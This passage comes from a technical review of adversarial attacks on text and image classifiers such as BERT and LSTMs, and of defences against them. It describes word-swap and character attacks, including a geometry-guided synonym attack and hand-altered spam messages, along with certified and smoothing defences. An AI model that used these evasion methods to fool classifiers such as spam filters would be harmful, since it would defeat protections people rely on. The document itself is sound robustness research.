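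Paiton and colleagues report the networks' accuracy after changes of a fixed Euclidean length to the images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Those accuracies give the number of images, out of 100, whose boundary lies within each distance.

| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Training on attacked images, 1st direction | Training on attacked images, 10th direction |
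|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In ordinary image networks, then, samples do lie close to the boundary. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, alters each value by about 0.0018, which is less than half the smallest step in a standard image file. The boundary is nearly as close in the tenth direction, and beyond that its distance grows ever more slowly. In the ordinary network, the changes became visible only beyond the 50th direction.

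The researchers also tried 100 random mixtures of the directions they had found for each image, and the boundary was close along these mixtures as well. The measured distances exclude mixtures that reached invalid pixel values before a boundary, up to 60% of them for the ordinary network. The boundary is therefore close in much of this 50-dimensional space but not in all of it.

A single flat boundary would not produce this pattern. If an exact search found the direction perpendicular to it, every direction at a right angle to that one would run parallel to the boundary and never meet it. Even nine flat boundaries, one for each rival class, would account for only nine directions. The boundary must therefore curve around the image, unless the search was quite inexact. Direct measurements support this, since at every boundary point the researchers examined, the surface bent towards the image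 in some directions and away from it in others. Boundary tilting, which brings one flat surface close to the samples, can be only part of the explanation for these networks. The results are also evidence against the early idea that misclassified images form small isolated pockets.

Training on attacked images moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. The median distance in the first direction rose from a little over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. A much larger network with ordinary training had nearly the same distances as the smaller one. The images had 3,072 values in every case, so high dimension alone does not force the boundary to be as close as it is after ordinary training.

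How close samples lie to the boundary also depends on the data. Distances were much larger for handwritten digits, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the 500 digits tested.

### Distances in embedding space

For text, the nearest equivalent is to perturb the embeddings. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT on several tasks and then trained a single vector to harm classification as much as possible when added to every token embedding in every text. They limited its length to between 0.05 and 0.2, well below that of a typical embedding, and compared it with a random vector of the same length. The table gives accuracy in per cent on film-review sentences (92.9 unperturbed) and on judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (91.8 unperturbed).

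| Length of the added vector | Reviews, random | Reviews, trained | Questions, random | Questions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 92.9 | 82.3 | 91.7 | 89.7 |
| 0.15 | 93.0 | 70.4 | 91.6 | 84.4 |
| 0.2 | 93.1 | 58.5 | 91.5 | 49.9 |

With a vector of length 0.2, accuracy on the reviews fell by 34 points, so at least 34% of the sentences had a boundary within 0.2 per token. The true share is probably higher, because the same vector was used for every text, and a separate search for each text would find shorter perturbations that cross the boundary.

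But no attacker can type such a vector. At length 0.2, a token in the review classifier still kept 84% of its five nearest neighbours on average, so words mostly stayed near the same words. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, replacing a token with its nearest neighbour changes at least one entry of the embedding by 0.106 in the median case, and by 0.030 for the closest pair in the vocabulary. A vector of length 0.2 spread evenly over BERT's 768 entries changes each by about 0.007. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a boundary can evidently be much closer to a text than any other text is.

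The nearest real texts may also be useless to an attacker. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) looked for the single-token swaps that move the embeddings least in a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. Most of these swaps replaced punctuation marks or numbers, which rarely affect a review's sentiment.

In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how far the embedding of one word can move, with all the others fixed, before the label can change. Computing this distance exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so they computed lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they passed a whole region of possible embeddings through the network at once and checked that no point in it could change the label. For the upper bound, they searched for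 real replacement words with a suitable part of speech that changed the label. They expressed distances as a share of the embedding's diameter, the largest distance a word could move.

The table shows their results for embeddings with 50 entries, averaged over 100 texts from each dataset. The classifiers were convolutional networks and LSTMs.

| Dataset | Guaranteed safe distance | Texts that one replacement can flip | Words with a replacement that flips the label |
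|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, up to 100 words | 1.8% of diameter | 39.7% | 5.1% |
| AG News | 0.5% | 22.4% | 10.8% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 0.7% | 81.1% | 37.4% |
| Short news items, seven classes | 0.1% | 96.5% | 34.0% |

The published upper bounds on the distance to the boundary are high, at 65% to 95% of the diameter, because they count the full diameter for every word without a successful replacement. Where replacing one word can flip the label, the boundary is on average within about 4% to 6% of the diameter.

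Many of these replacements are not adversarial examples because they change the text's meaning. For example, "championship" became "wrestling" in a sports story, and "many" became "worst" in a positive review. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only very similar words, they could flip just 2% of the texts that their sentiment classifier had labelled correctly. So a text may be close to the boundary even though most edits that preserve its meaning move it in other directions.

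With very small embeddings, the guaranteed distance for some words exceeded the whole diameter, so no replacement could flip the label. On one-sentence reviews, the guaranteed distance fell from 28% of the diameter with 5 dimensions to 0.2% with 100. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that larger embeddings make classifiers more fragile, and they found the same trend when they searched for real replacements. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found no such trend between 100 and 1,100 dimensions. Both could be right if most of the loss occurs below 100. But the guaranteed distance may also underestimate the true distance by more as the dimension grows, which would exaggerate the effect.

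### Attacks that follow the boundary

These distances are measured in embedding space, whereas the hyperplane lies in feature space. Meng and Wattenhofer's *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the margin in feature space to guide an attack on a convolutional network and an LSTM. In each round, the attack picks the most important remaining word and uses DeepFool to find the boundary point nearest to the text's feature vector. It then tries each WordNet synonym of the word and keeps the one that moves the feature vector farthest towards that point.

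The attack fooled the convolutional network on 96.1% of the IMDB reviews that the network had labelled correctly, and the LSTM on 99.1%, by changing about 3% of the words, or eight in a review of average length. On AG News it fooled them on 86.5% and 87.1% of the stories by changing six or seven words out of 43. PWWS, the older WordNet attack, succeeded less often on IMDB (89.0% and 84.1%), but on AG News it did almost as well against the convolutional network while changing fewer words.

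A geometry-based attack's success on IMDB is weak evidence about margins. With two classes, the synonym that moves a review farthest towards the hyperplane also lowers the score gap most, and attacks that don't use the geometry tend to choose that synonym too.

Meng and Wattenhofer give distances for six example texts, and these are more revealing. The table shows some of the swaps. A negative distance means the text has crossed the boundary.

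| Swap | Confidence in the correct label before | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tedious" to "wordy" | 99.4% | 2.45 | −1.89 |
| "slammer" to "jailhouse" | 99.8% | 2.64 | −0.98 |
| "killer" to "slayer" | 98.2% | 1.59 | −1.60 |
| "great" to "smashing" | 96.4% | 1.56 | 0.01 |
| "boredom" to "ennui" | 84.2% | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Changing "tedious" to "wordy" moved the review by 4.34 in the direction of the boundary, nearly twice its margin. The "killer" and "slayer" versions of the same news story lie equally far from the boundary on opposite sides. These texts were not borderline cases, yet one synonym moved each of them well across the boundary, as one would expect if the embeddings or the encoder turn a small change of wording into a large change of features. We cannot tell how common this is from six examples chosen as illustrations, or whether a margin of 2.45 is wide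 or narrow for these networks without knowing the typical distance between classes.

Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, trained one network to compress a news story into a vector and another to turn the vector back into text. They shifted each entry of the vector by 0.05 and checked whether the resulting text got a different label. It did for 33% of science and technology stories but only 15% of world news. These rates are little help in judging how far the stories lie from the boundary, because the rebuilt text could be a different story even without the shift. For example, a report about American cyclists came back as one about cricket.

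None of these text studies measured the feature margins of a fine-tuned transformer over a whole test set, compared them with the distances between classes, and checked whether the texts with the smallest margins were the easiest to attack. La Malfa and colleagues left attention networks for later work. *Geometry matters* (2020) looked for fragile texts in BERT and two older kinds of network, but left the link between distance to the boundary and resistance to rewording as a question for future work. There is therefore good evidence that texts lie close to the boundary in embedding space, but little evidence that they lie close to the hyperplanes in feature space.

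### How rarely random noise reaches a hyperplane

A nearby boundary makes a classifier far more vulnerable to an attacker than to random noise. Suppose that a feature vector with 768 entries lies at distance $m$ from a flat boundary. Only the part of a perturbation along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, moves the vector closer. An attacker can put the whole perturbation in that direction. A random perturbation is spread over 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so the part along the normal is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 1/28, of its length.

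The component of the noise along the normal has an almost exactly Gaussian distribution. If the noise is ten times as long as the margin $m$, this component has a standard deviation of $10m/27.7$, or $0.36m$. The noise crosses the boundary only if the component exceeds $m$ in the direction of the boundary. That is 2.77 standard deviations, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

| Length of the noise, in margins | Probability of crossing |
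|---|---|
| 5 | less than 1 in 10 million |
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 28 | 16% |
| 50 | 29% |

The probability of crossing the boundary never reaches 50%, because half of all random pushes lead away from it. The probability is lower still if noise is added to every token separately. Twenty tokens have 15,360 embedding entries in total, so the typical component of the noise along the normal is only 1/124 of its length. This explains why Gao and Oates's random vectors did no harm. They were as long as the trained ones, and with a flat boundary they would have needed to be many times longer to do similar damage.

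Sutton and colleagues proved a general bound. If noise comes evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ in $n$ dimensions, it crosses a flat boundary at distance $\epsilon$ with a probability of at most

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\Big)^{n/2}.$$

For noise of ten margins in 768 dimensions this gives 1.1%, which is safely above the 0.3% calculated directly.

They also tested real image networks that each separated two classes. For every image they could attack, they drew 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the successful attack and checked whether any caused an error. The table gives the median results on test images, in per cent.

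| Images | Vulnerable to the attack | Flipped by noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 53.0 | 0.1 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| Traffic signs | 77.0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 36.1 |

Noise is thus much weaker than an attack, but stronger than the flat-boundary calculation predicts. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, 2,000 tries at ten times the margin should flip about 0.003% of the images, but they flipped 40.6%. The attack may have missed the shortest way to the boundary, which would mean the noise was longer than ten true margins. An attack 1.6 times as long as necessary would be enough to explain the difference. The curved boundaries that Paiton and colleagues found would also help to explain it. Noise of ten margins has a length of only 0.18 margins along one given direction, but about 1.3 margins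 within a given set of fifty directions, so it can reach a boundary that is close in all of them.

A classifier with a small margin can pass a random-noise test that a classifier with zero margin would fail, even though an attacker could defeat both. In Sutton and colleagues' model of two half-balls, suppose the radius is 1, each flat face is 0.05 from the boundary and there are 768 dimensions. According to their formulas, a well-aimed change of length 0.2 flips at least 99.98% of the samples, while random noise of length 0.5 flips at most 0.5%. If the margin is zero, so that the faces touch, the same noise flips about 15% of the samples, regardless of the number of dimensions.

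Training with random noise also does little to protect against attacks. When Sutton and colleagues added large random noise to the training images, the networks lost much of their accuracy and were barely less vulnerable.

The hyperplane-margin explanation accounts well for errors under attack through samples' closeness to the boundary. But closeness explains errors under random noise only if the noise is much longer than the margin or tends to point toward the boundary.

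### Why a typo is not a random push

Typos are random noise, but the shifts they cause in embedding space are large and uneven across directions. When a tokenizer splits "fnuny" into several tokens, each token's embedding reflects the other words it occurs in, which may have nothing to do with humour. The extra tokens also change the position of every later token, so the encoder receives a different vector for each one. Older classifiers that read whole words usually replace a misspelled word with an "unknown word" marker, which in effect deletes it.

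Losing a word moves a review's feature vector in a definite direction. Suppose that "funny" moves the vector by 0.5 along the normal, towards the positive side. A typo that destroys the word removes that 0.5, whereas a random push would need a length of about 14 to typically move the vector that far. The effects of typos can also add up. If ten typos each remove 0.1 of support for the correct label, the vector moves by 1, but ten pushes of 0.1 along the normal with random signs partly cancel and typically move it by about 0.32. A classifier can therefore withstand long random vectors and still misclassify a message with several misspelled words, even if its margin is not especially small.

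A single misspelling can flip a label, as "flim" did for Liang and colleagues' classifier, but an attacker chose that typo. Belinkov and Bisk reported in 2018 that both natural and artificial noise break neural machine translation systems, a result that La Malfa and colleagues cite among the known weaknesses of language models.

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to detect spam text messages with 98.75% accuracy. They then altered a few spam messages by hand, for example by writing "netw0rk cust0mer" and "URG3NT", adding stray spaces and ending with a polite phrase. The predicted probability of spam mostly changed little, and the model still classified every altered message as spam. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, and spam is an easy case. A message that begins "WINNER!!" and includes a claim code still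 has plenty of signs of spam after two of its words are altered, whereas the verdict of a one-sentence film review may depend on a single adjective.

Which typos matter should depend on whether errors come mainly from small margins or from damaged words. If closeness to the hyperplane is the main cause, the texts with the smallest feature margins should be misclassified whichever word the typo hits. If lost words are the main cause, errors should occur when typos hit the words that carry the label, and correcting the spelling of those few words should restore the correct label. Typos elsewhere should then be nearly harmless, even in texts with small margins.

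## Whether a wider margin makes text classifiers more robust

If text classifiers fail under attack because their boundaries are close to the texts, moving the boundaries away should make the classifiers harder to fool. Researchers have trained text classifiers in several ways that should widen this distance, and many of them withstand attacks better. But an attacker may also need more edits because each edit changes the encoder's output less, or because the classifier was trained on attacked texts. An improvement supports the hyperplane-margin explanation only if it comes from a hyperplane farther from the feature vectors.

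### Prototypes in place of a linear head

Sourati and colleagues hold that ordinary text classifiers are sensitive to noise because they draw hyperplanes between samples of different classes. In their alternative, the head compares each text with $Q$ prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_Q$. The encoder turns the text into a feature vector $h$ as usual. The network then measures the distance $d$ from $h$ to every prototype, and a last layer without biases turns these distances into a score for each class $a$:

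$$s_a=\sum_{k=1}^{Q} v_{a,k}\,d(h,p_k).$$

Suppose a news classifier has one prototype for sport and one for business, and each class gives a weight of −1 to the distance from its own prototype and 0 to the distance from the other. A story at distance 1 from the sport prototype and 4 from the business prototype scores −1 for sport and −4 for business, so the classifier labels it "sport".

The prototypes start at random positions, and training moves them while it adjusts the encoder. The loss has four terms:

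$$A+\lambda_c C+\lambda_i I-\lambda_s S.$$

- $A$ is the usual cross-entropy, which rewards correct labels.
- $C$ is the average distance from a training text to its nearest prototype. Lowering it gathers the texts into clusters around the prototypes.
- $I$ is the average distance from a prototype to its nearest training text. Lowering it keeps every prototype close to a real text that a person can read.
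- $S$ is the average distance between two prototypes. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the prototypes apart.

According to *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), larger distances between class prototypes put buffers between the classes and should therefore improve robustness.

Sourati and colleagues built their networks on three pretrained encoders: BART's encoder, ELECTRA, and a reduced version of BERT. Training did not converge when they adjusted all the layers, so they froze everything except the encoder's last layer, both in their networks and in the comparison models, which had an ordinary head. The texts came from IMDB, AG News and DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in nine classes. Of the five attacks they ran, TextFooler, PWWS and BAE swap words, and DeepWordBug changes characters in the words that matter most. TextBugger does both, for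 example by replacing a word with a similar one or inserting a space into it.

The table gives TextFooler's attack success rate against BERT, in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary head | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average over settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88.8 | 70.5 | 82.1 |
| DBpedia | 61.3 | 41.0 | 51.3 |
| IMDB | 99.9 | 79.8 | 92.4 |

With the best settings, the prototype networks were harder to attack for every encoder, dataset and attack, but they were still weak. Based on the attack success rates, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 10% to 27% on AG News and from almost nothing to 19% on IMDB. Part of the lead in the "best" column is probably luck, because Sourati and colleagues tried 270 combinations of settings (five numbers of prototypes, three values for each $\lambda$ and two kinds of distance) and picked the most robust one.

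A second test used altered texts that had already fooled three other models. With the best settings, the prototype networks labelled these texts more accurately than ordinary networks in 93.7% of the conditions, but when averaged over all settings, they did so in only 31.2%.

### Did the prototypes widen the margin?

Sourati and colleagues report the average distance from texts to prototypes, but they did not measure margins, the distances from texts to the boundary between classes. The settings they varied give indirect evidence, most of it against the margin account. A larger $\lambda_s$ pushes the prototypes apart, which should widen the gaps between classes, but it made no difference to robustness. A larger $\lambda_c$ gathers the texts more tightly around the prototypes, which should also widen the gaps, but it made the networks easier to attack. Sourati and colleagues attribute this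 to a loss of diversity among the feature vectors. Networks with only two prototypes were also less robust than networks with more.

Pushing the prototypes apart may achieve nothing because the encoder can scale up its features, as in Nar and colleagues' first attempt at differential training.

The new head does not do away with flat boundaries either. Suppose that $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance, and write $\delta_k$ for $v_{a,k}-v_{b,k}$. The score gap between classes $a$ and $b$ is then

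$$\sum_k\delta_k\|h-p_k\|^2=\Big(\sum_k\delta_k\Big)h\cdot h-2\Big(\sum_k\delta_k p_k\Big)\cdot h+\sum_k\delta_k\,p_k\cdot p_k.$$

If the $\delta_k$ add up to zero, the first term vanishes and the boundary is a hyperplane, as it is for the nearest-centre rule. Otherwise the boundary is a sphere. Plain Euclidean distances allow more complicated curves, but a curved boundary can be just as close to the texts as a flat one.

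One of their examples suggests that the encoder is still part of the problem. TextFooler changed one "saint" to "street" in an encyclopedia entry about Saint Eigrad, a sixth-century Welsh saint. The network's label changed from the class for people to the class for places, and the two prototypes that counted most in the decision changed from ones for people to ones for places. The edit seems to have moved the feature vector a long way, not just past a nearby boundary. A reader might also hesitate over a "street of North Wales", so this is not a clean example.

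To support the claim that prototypes widen the margin, Sourati and colleagues cite *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022), which shows how to compute the exact size of the smallest adversarial change for classifiers that pick the nearest prototype. The calculation applies to changes in the space where the prototypes lie, and a text classifier uses an encoder to map words into that space.

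### Changing the head but not the encoder

Sourati and colleagues trained the encoder's last layer together with the prototypes, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of moving the boundary from the effect of making the encoder steadier. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) separated these effects in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, but for images.

They trained an image encoder in the ordinary way, froze it, and put three heads on it. The first was the linear head from the original training. The second was a linear support vector machine, which looks for hyperplanes with a wide margin. The third passed one prototype image per class through the same encoder and assigned each new image to the class of the nearest prototype.

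They then repeated this with an encoder trained to stretch distances less. For every training image $x$, they sampled a noisy copy $y$ and added a penalty of

$$\max\big(0,\ \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\|^2-L^2\|x-y\|^2\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the encoder and $L$ is the desired limit on stretching, here 0.032. The table shows the average Euclidean length of the change that a strong attack needed to flip the label of a handwritten digit.

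| Head | Ordinary encoder | Encoder trained to stretch less |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| Support vector machine | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| One prototype per class | 1.57 | 2.93 |

With one prototype per class, the third head is equivalent to a linear head, by the nearest-centre calculation. It differs from the other two only in where its hyperplanes lie. Moving the hyperplanes therefore made the necessary change 73% longer, while training the encoder to stretch less made it 97% longer with a linear head. This is good evidence that the position of the hyperplane can matter, although the attacks on the prototype head followed a different loss and may have been less effective.

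The support vector machine head did not improve robustness, although it is the one designed to produce a wide margin. It separates each class from all the others together, so it does not maximise the distance between any two classes. It also gives most weight to the samples closest to the boundary, which Tanay and Griffin found can reduce the typical sample's distance from the boundary.

Moving the hyperplanes alone did not protect against larger changes. When the attacker could change each pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every head on the ordinary encoder. The prototype head on the steadier encoder kept an accuracy of about 53%.

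The results on photographs were less clear. The prototype heads again needed larger changes than the linear ones, but the steadier encoder did not measurably help them. On CIFAR-10 they needed a change of 0.194 with either encoder. The penalty had only partly worked there, since 95% of sampled pairs still exceeded the stretching limit. The penalty also lowered the linear head's accuracy on unaltered images from 79.0% to 76.3%, and on a set of larger photographs from 73.2% to 65.2%.

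Khan and colleagues also describe a mistake that made their networks look far more robust than they were, and that could do the same for many other defences. In early experiments, their attack tried to raise the complete training loss, including the penalty on stretching. The penalty steered the attack away from harmful changes.

### Pulling synonyms together

In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) argue that synonyms often have very different embeddings in the first layer of a text classifier, so swapping one for another can greatly change the classifier's input while hardly changing the meaning. They address this with a triplet loss, which compares a word with its synonyms and with unrelated words.

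For each word $w$, they collect a set $S$ of up to eight synonyms and a set $N$ of random words from the dictionary. If $d$ is the Euclidean distance between two embeddings, the word adds

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{w'\in S}d(w,w')\;-\;\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\tilde w\in N}\min\big(d(w,\tilde w),\alpha\big)\;+\;\alpha$$

to the ordinary loss. Lowering the first term pulls synonyms closer, and the second term rewards distance from the random words up to a limit $\alpha$. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 6, the synonyms lie at an average distance of 2, and the random words all lie at distance 4. The loss is 2 − 4 + 6 = 4. Once the random words are at least 6 away, the loss is 2, and only pulling the synonyms closer can lower it further.

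BERT splits rare words into fragments, so these words have no single embedding to move. Yang and colleagues therefore added whole words to its vocabulary until it covered the 50,000 most frequent words in the dataset. Accuracy under the PWWS attack on IMDB was 81.2% with 50,000 words, compared with 64.7% with 30,000.

PWWS reduced the accuracy of BERT trained without the triplet loss to 16.6% on IMDB. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, a genetic attack cut ordinary BERT's accuracy to 10.3%. The triplet-trained version had 70.0% accuracy under that attack and under three others. Training BERT on IMDB with the triplet loss took 12 minutes per epoch, one minute more than ordinary training.

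In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues froze the embeddings from a triplet-trained BERT and trained a new BERT on top in the ordinary way. It kept 79.7% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 22.0% for a BERT with its original embeddings frozen. A convolutional network using embeddings from a triplet-trained LSTM kept 79.2%. The later layers and the head had no special training in these tests, so the steadier embeddings were enough to produce the improvement.

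This supports the view that the encoder magnifies small changes and that much of the problem lies in the embedding layer. After training, the word "substantial" lay at an average distance of 0.0004 from the words in one of its synonym sets and 6.69 from unrelated words, so replacing it with one of those synonyms barely moves the text. The decision boundary may still be as close to the text in embedding distance as before, but the attacker has no listed synonym that would move the text across it.

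The protection therefore depends on the synonym list. Yang and colleagues used the same rule to define synonyms for attackers and defenders, allowing at most eight words within a fixed distance in a separate set of word vectors. The protection doesn't cover typos or looser synonyms. The closest earlier method, synonym encoding, has the same limit. It replaces every word with a fixed code for its synonym group before the text reaches the classifier, and BERT trained this way was 72.3% accurate under the PWWS attack on IMDB.

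### Training on attacked texts

The most direct way to push the boundary away from the training texts is to attack them during training and train the classifier on the altered versions with their correct labels. Sourati and colleagues compared their prototypes with the simplest form of this method, which adds altered texts to the training set. On texts that had fooled three other models, this method did better than the prototypes in 71.2% of the conditions. For BART on DBpedia, accuracy on TextFooler's texts was 71.3% with an ordinary head, 74.8% with prototypes, and 94.0% with added training texts. However, the classifier was trained on the same kinds of edits used in the test, so better data would explain the improvement as well as a wider margin would.

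Generating attacked texts is slow, because every attack must search through possible words. Researchers therefore often attack the embeddings, where they can follow the gradient. A 2021 method called ASCC, which Yang and colleagues used as a baseline, replaces each word's embedding with a mixture of its synonyms' embeddings:

$$\hat v=\sum_i c_i\,v_i,\qquad c_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i c_i=1.$$

The attack adjusts the weights $c_i$ to raise the loss, and the classifier then trains on the resulting mixtures. These fill the region between the synonyms, so the classifier must also be correct at points that don't correspond to any word. FreeLB instead adds a small adversarial vector to the embeddings without using synonyms.

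Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, list how such defences for BERT fare against TextFooler on IMDB. With ordinary training, accuracy under attack was 10.3%. FreeLB raised it to 29.0%, and FreeLB++, a variant with a wider search, raised it to 45.3%. Both were also about one percentage point more accurate than ordinary training on unaltered reviews.

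ASCC did worse, with 19.4% accuracy under TextFooler. Yang and colleagues had measured 65.1% for BERT trained with ASCC when PWWS attacked it using the short synonym lists. TextFooler uses a different method from PWWS and also chooses from up to 50 candidates per word. Much of ASCC's apparent robustness probably came from testing it with attacks limited to the words it had trained on.

Training on attacked embeddings enlarges the input margin by design, since it penalises any wrong label within a certain distance of a training text. The network can achieve this by moving the hyperplane, by making the encoder respond less to changes in the input, or both. In adversarially trained image networks, Su and colleagues found that the class averages were as evenly spread as in ordinary networks and that the encoder had changed. One could investigate this in FreeLB++ by measuring the feature margin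 and how far TextFooler's swaps move the feature vector, before and after adversarial training, both as a share of the distance between class averages.

### Proving that no listed swap works

Certified defences try to prove that no combination of allowed swaps can change a text's label.

Interval bound propagation encloses the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a box, defined by the lowest and highest value of each entry. It then computes bounds on each later layer's output. In the first example of a hyperplane, the feature vector is (1, 0.5) and the weight difference is (3, 4), so the score gap is 5. If the swaps can move each feature by at most 0.5, the gap can fall by at most 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the label is safe. If they can move each feature by 0.8, the bound allows a fall of 5.6, and the proof fails. The label may still be safe, because perhaps no swap moves both features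 by the full amount at once.

Training can minimise the loss at the worst corner of the final box, which both widens the gap and shrinks the box. The resulting classifiers keep their accuracy under attack. For example, a convolutional network on IMDB had an accuracy between 75.9% and 76.6% under each of four attacks. But the boxes grow looser with every layer, and Yang and colleagues left this method out of their tests on BERT because current techniques could not give tight enough bounds. Training an LSTM on IMDB this way also took 48 minutes per epoch instead of one.

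Bouri and Saoud bound the network's sensitivity more cheaply. They compute a matrix $M$ whose entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, whatever the input. If the input entries change by $\delta_j$, output $i$ changes by at most

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

Adding the sum of all the entries of $M$ to the loss makes the encoder less sensitive, and this penalty does not involve the hyperplane. An LSTM trained this way kept 76.8% accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack, compared with 0.2% after ordinary training. The sum of the bounds fell by only about half, from 96.5 to 45.3. If the feature margin stayed the same, halving the sensitivity should roughly double the number of words an attacker has to change, which seems too little to explain the gain. Perhaps the bounds fell most in the directions of synonym substitutions, or the margin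 grew as well.

Bouri and Saoud report that BERT's accuracy is 90.6% under TextFooler, compared with 92.1% on unaltered reviews. They derive their bounds for LSTMs, convolutional networks and one state-space model, and use BERT as an embedding layer beneath these models. So the bounds do not appear to cover BERT's attention layers, and it is unclear why those layers would have stopped magnifying the effect of TextFooler's word swaps.

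They also describe a result of 84.3% on IMDB as "certified robust accuracy", but their results list the same figure as accuracy under one attack, PSO, which searches many combinations of swaps at once. This shows that PSO failed on that share of the reviews, which doesn't prove that every attack would.

In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) extend the method by also bounding the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. Their guarantee adds a second sum, over pairs of inputs. The first sum is a valid limit on its own and the second is never negative, so the longer formula cannot prove more than the shorter one. The extra penalty may still help in practice by making the network smoother.

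The reported gains are large but depend on a different way of counting. For a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% accuracy under the PSO attack, compared with 67.3% for the earlier method. But they counted only the questions that the network had labelled correctly before the attack, which were 63.3% of the total. The network therefore labelled about 57% of all questions correctly under attack. The earlier paper seems to have counted all sampled questions, and if so, the new method does worse.

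### Voting over randomly altered copies

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a form in which a program makes many copies of a text, randomly masking words or replacing them with similar ones. The classifier labels each copy, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction.

A simple version shows how this gives a guarantee. Suppose a text has $n$ words and each copy keeps $k$ of them, chosen at random, and masks the rest. An attacker who changes $r$ words can affect only the copies that contain at least one changed word. Their share is

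$$1-\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If a review has 100 words and each copy keeps 10 of them, changing four words affects 34.8% of the copies. If 90% of the copies of a positive review were labeled "positive", at least 55% still are after the change, so the review keeps its label. Changing five words affects 41.6% of the copies, so the share labeled "positive" could drop to 48.4%, and the label is no longer guaranteed.

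Smoothing can work even if the separating hyperplane stays close to the text. Random changes rarely push a sample across a nearby boundary, so most copies of a vulnerable text still get the right label, and a vote among them can be correct despite the narrow margin. The success of smoothing is therefore compatible with the hyperplane-margin explanation but does not test it.

In Bouri and Saoud's comparison on IMDB, BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 9.5% with SAFER, which votes over random synonyms, 22.0% with RanMASK, which masks words, and 84.4% with Text-CRS, a newer smoothing method. SAFER did no better than BERT without a defence. Bouri and Saoud point out that most certified defences assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, and TextFooler uses words outside SAFER's list.

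Voting over heavily altered copies of a text can also ruin accuracy. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tested a classifier that reads text together with images. Replacing 10% of the words at random lowered its accuracy from 100% to 75.7%, replacing 25% lowered it to 32.4%, and replacing 50% lowered it to 3.8%. When only words added at the end of the text were altered, accuracy at 50% was still 88.8%, but the guarantee then covers only attacks on those added words.

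### The cost in clean accuracy

For smaller networks, Bouri and Saoud used the same test settings as Yang and colleagues, so one table can show both sets of results. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered texts and under the PWWS attack.

| Training | Convolutional network, IMDB | LSTM, IMDB | Convolutional network, Yahoo! | LSTM, Yahoo! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7 → 0.6 | 89.1 → 0.2 | 72.6 → 6.8 | 74.7 → 12.2 |
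| Interval bounds | 81.7 → 75.9 | 77.6 → 67.5 | 63.1 → 54.9 | 54.3 → 47.3 |
| Synonym mixtures (ASCC) | 84.8 → 74.0 | 84.3 → 74.2 | 69.0 → 58.4 | 70.7 → 61.7 |
| Synonym encoding | 87.6 → 62.2 | 86.8 → 61.9 | 70.1 → 53.8 | 72.3 → 57.0 |
| Triplet loss | 88.1 → 81.1 | 87.2 → 79.0 | 69.4 → 65.1 | 71.4 → 67.8 |
| Bounded derivatives | 90.2 → 76.3 | 89.6 → 76.8 | 72.8 → 66.2 | 73.0 → 67.0 |

Interval bounds lowered the LSTM's accuracy on Yahoo! Answers by 20 points. The loose boxes force the classifier to be right for combinations of features that no text produces. The triplet loss lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Bounding the derivatives lowered it by at most 1.7 points and raised it slightly in three cases. The second-order version lowered accuracy more, from 89.7% to 79.4% for the convolutional network on IMDB.

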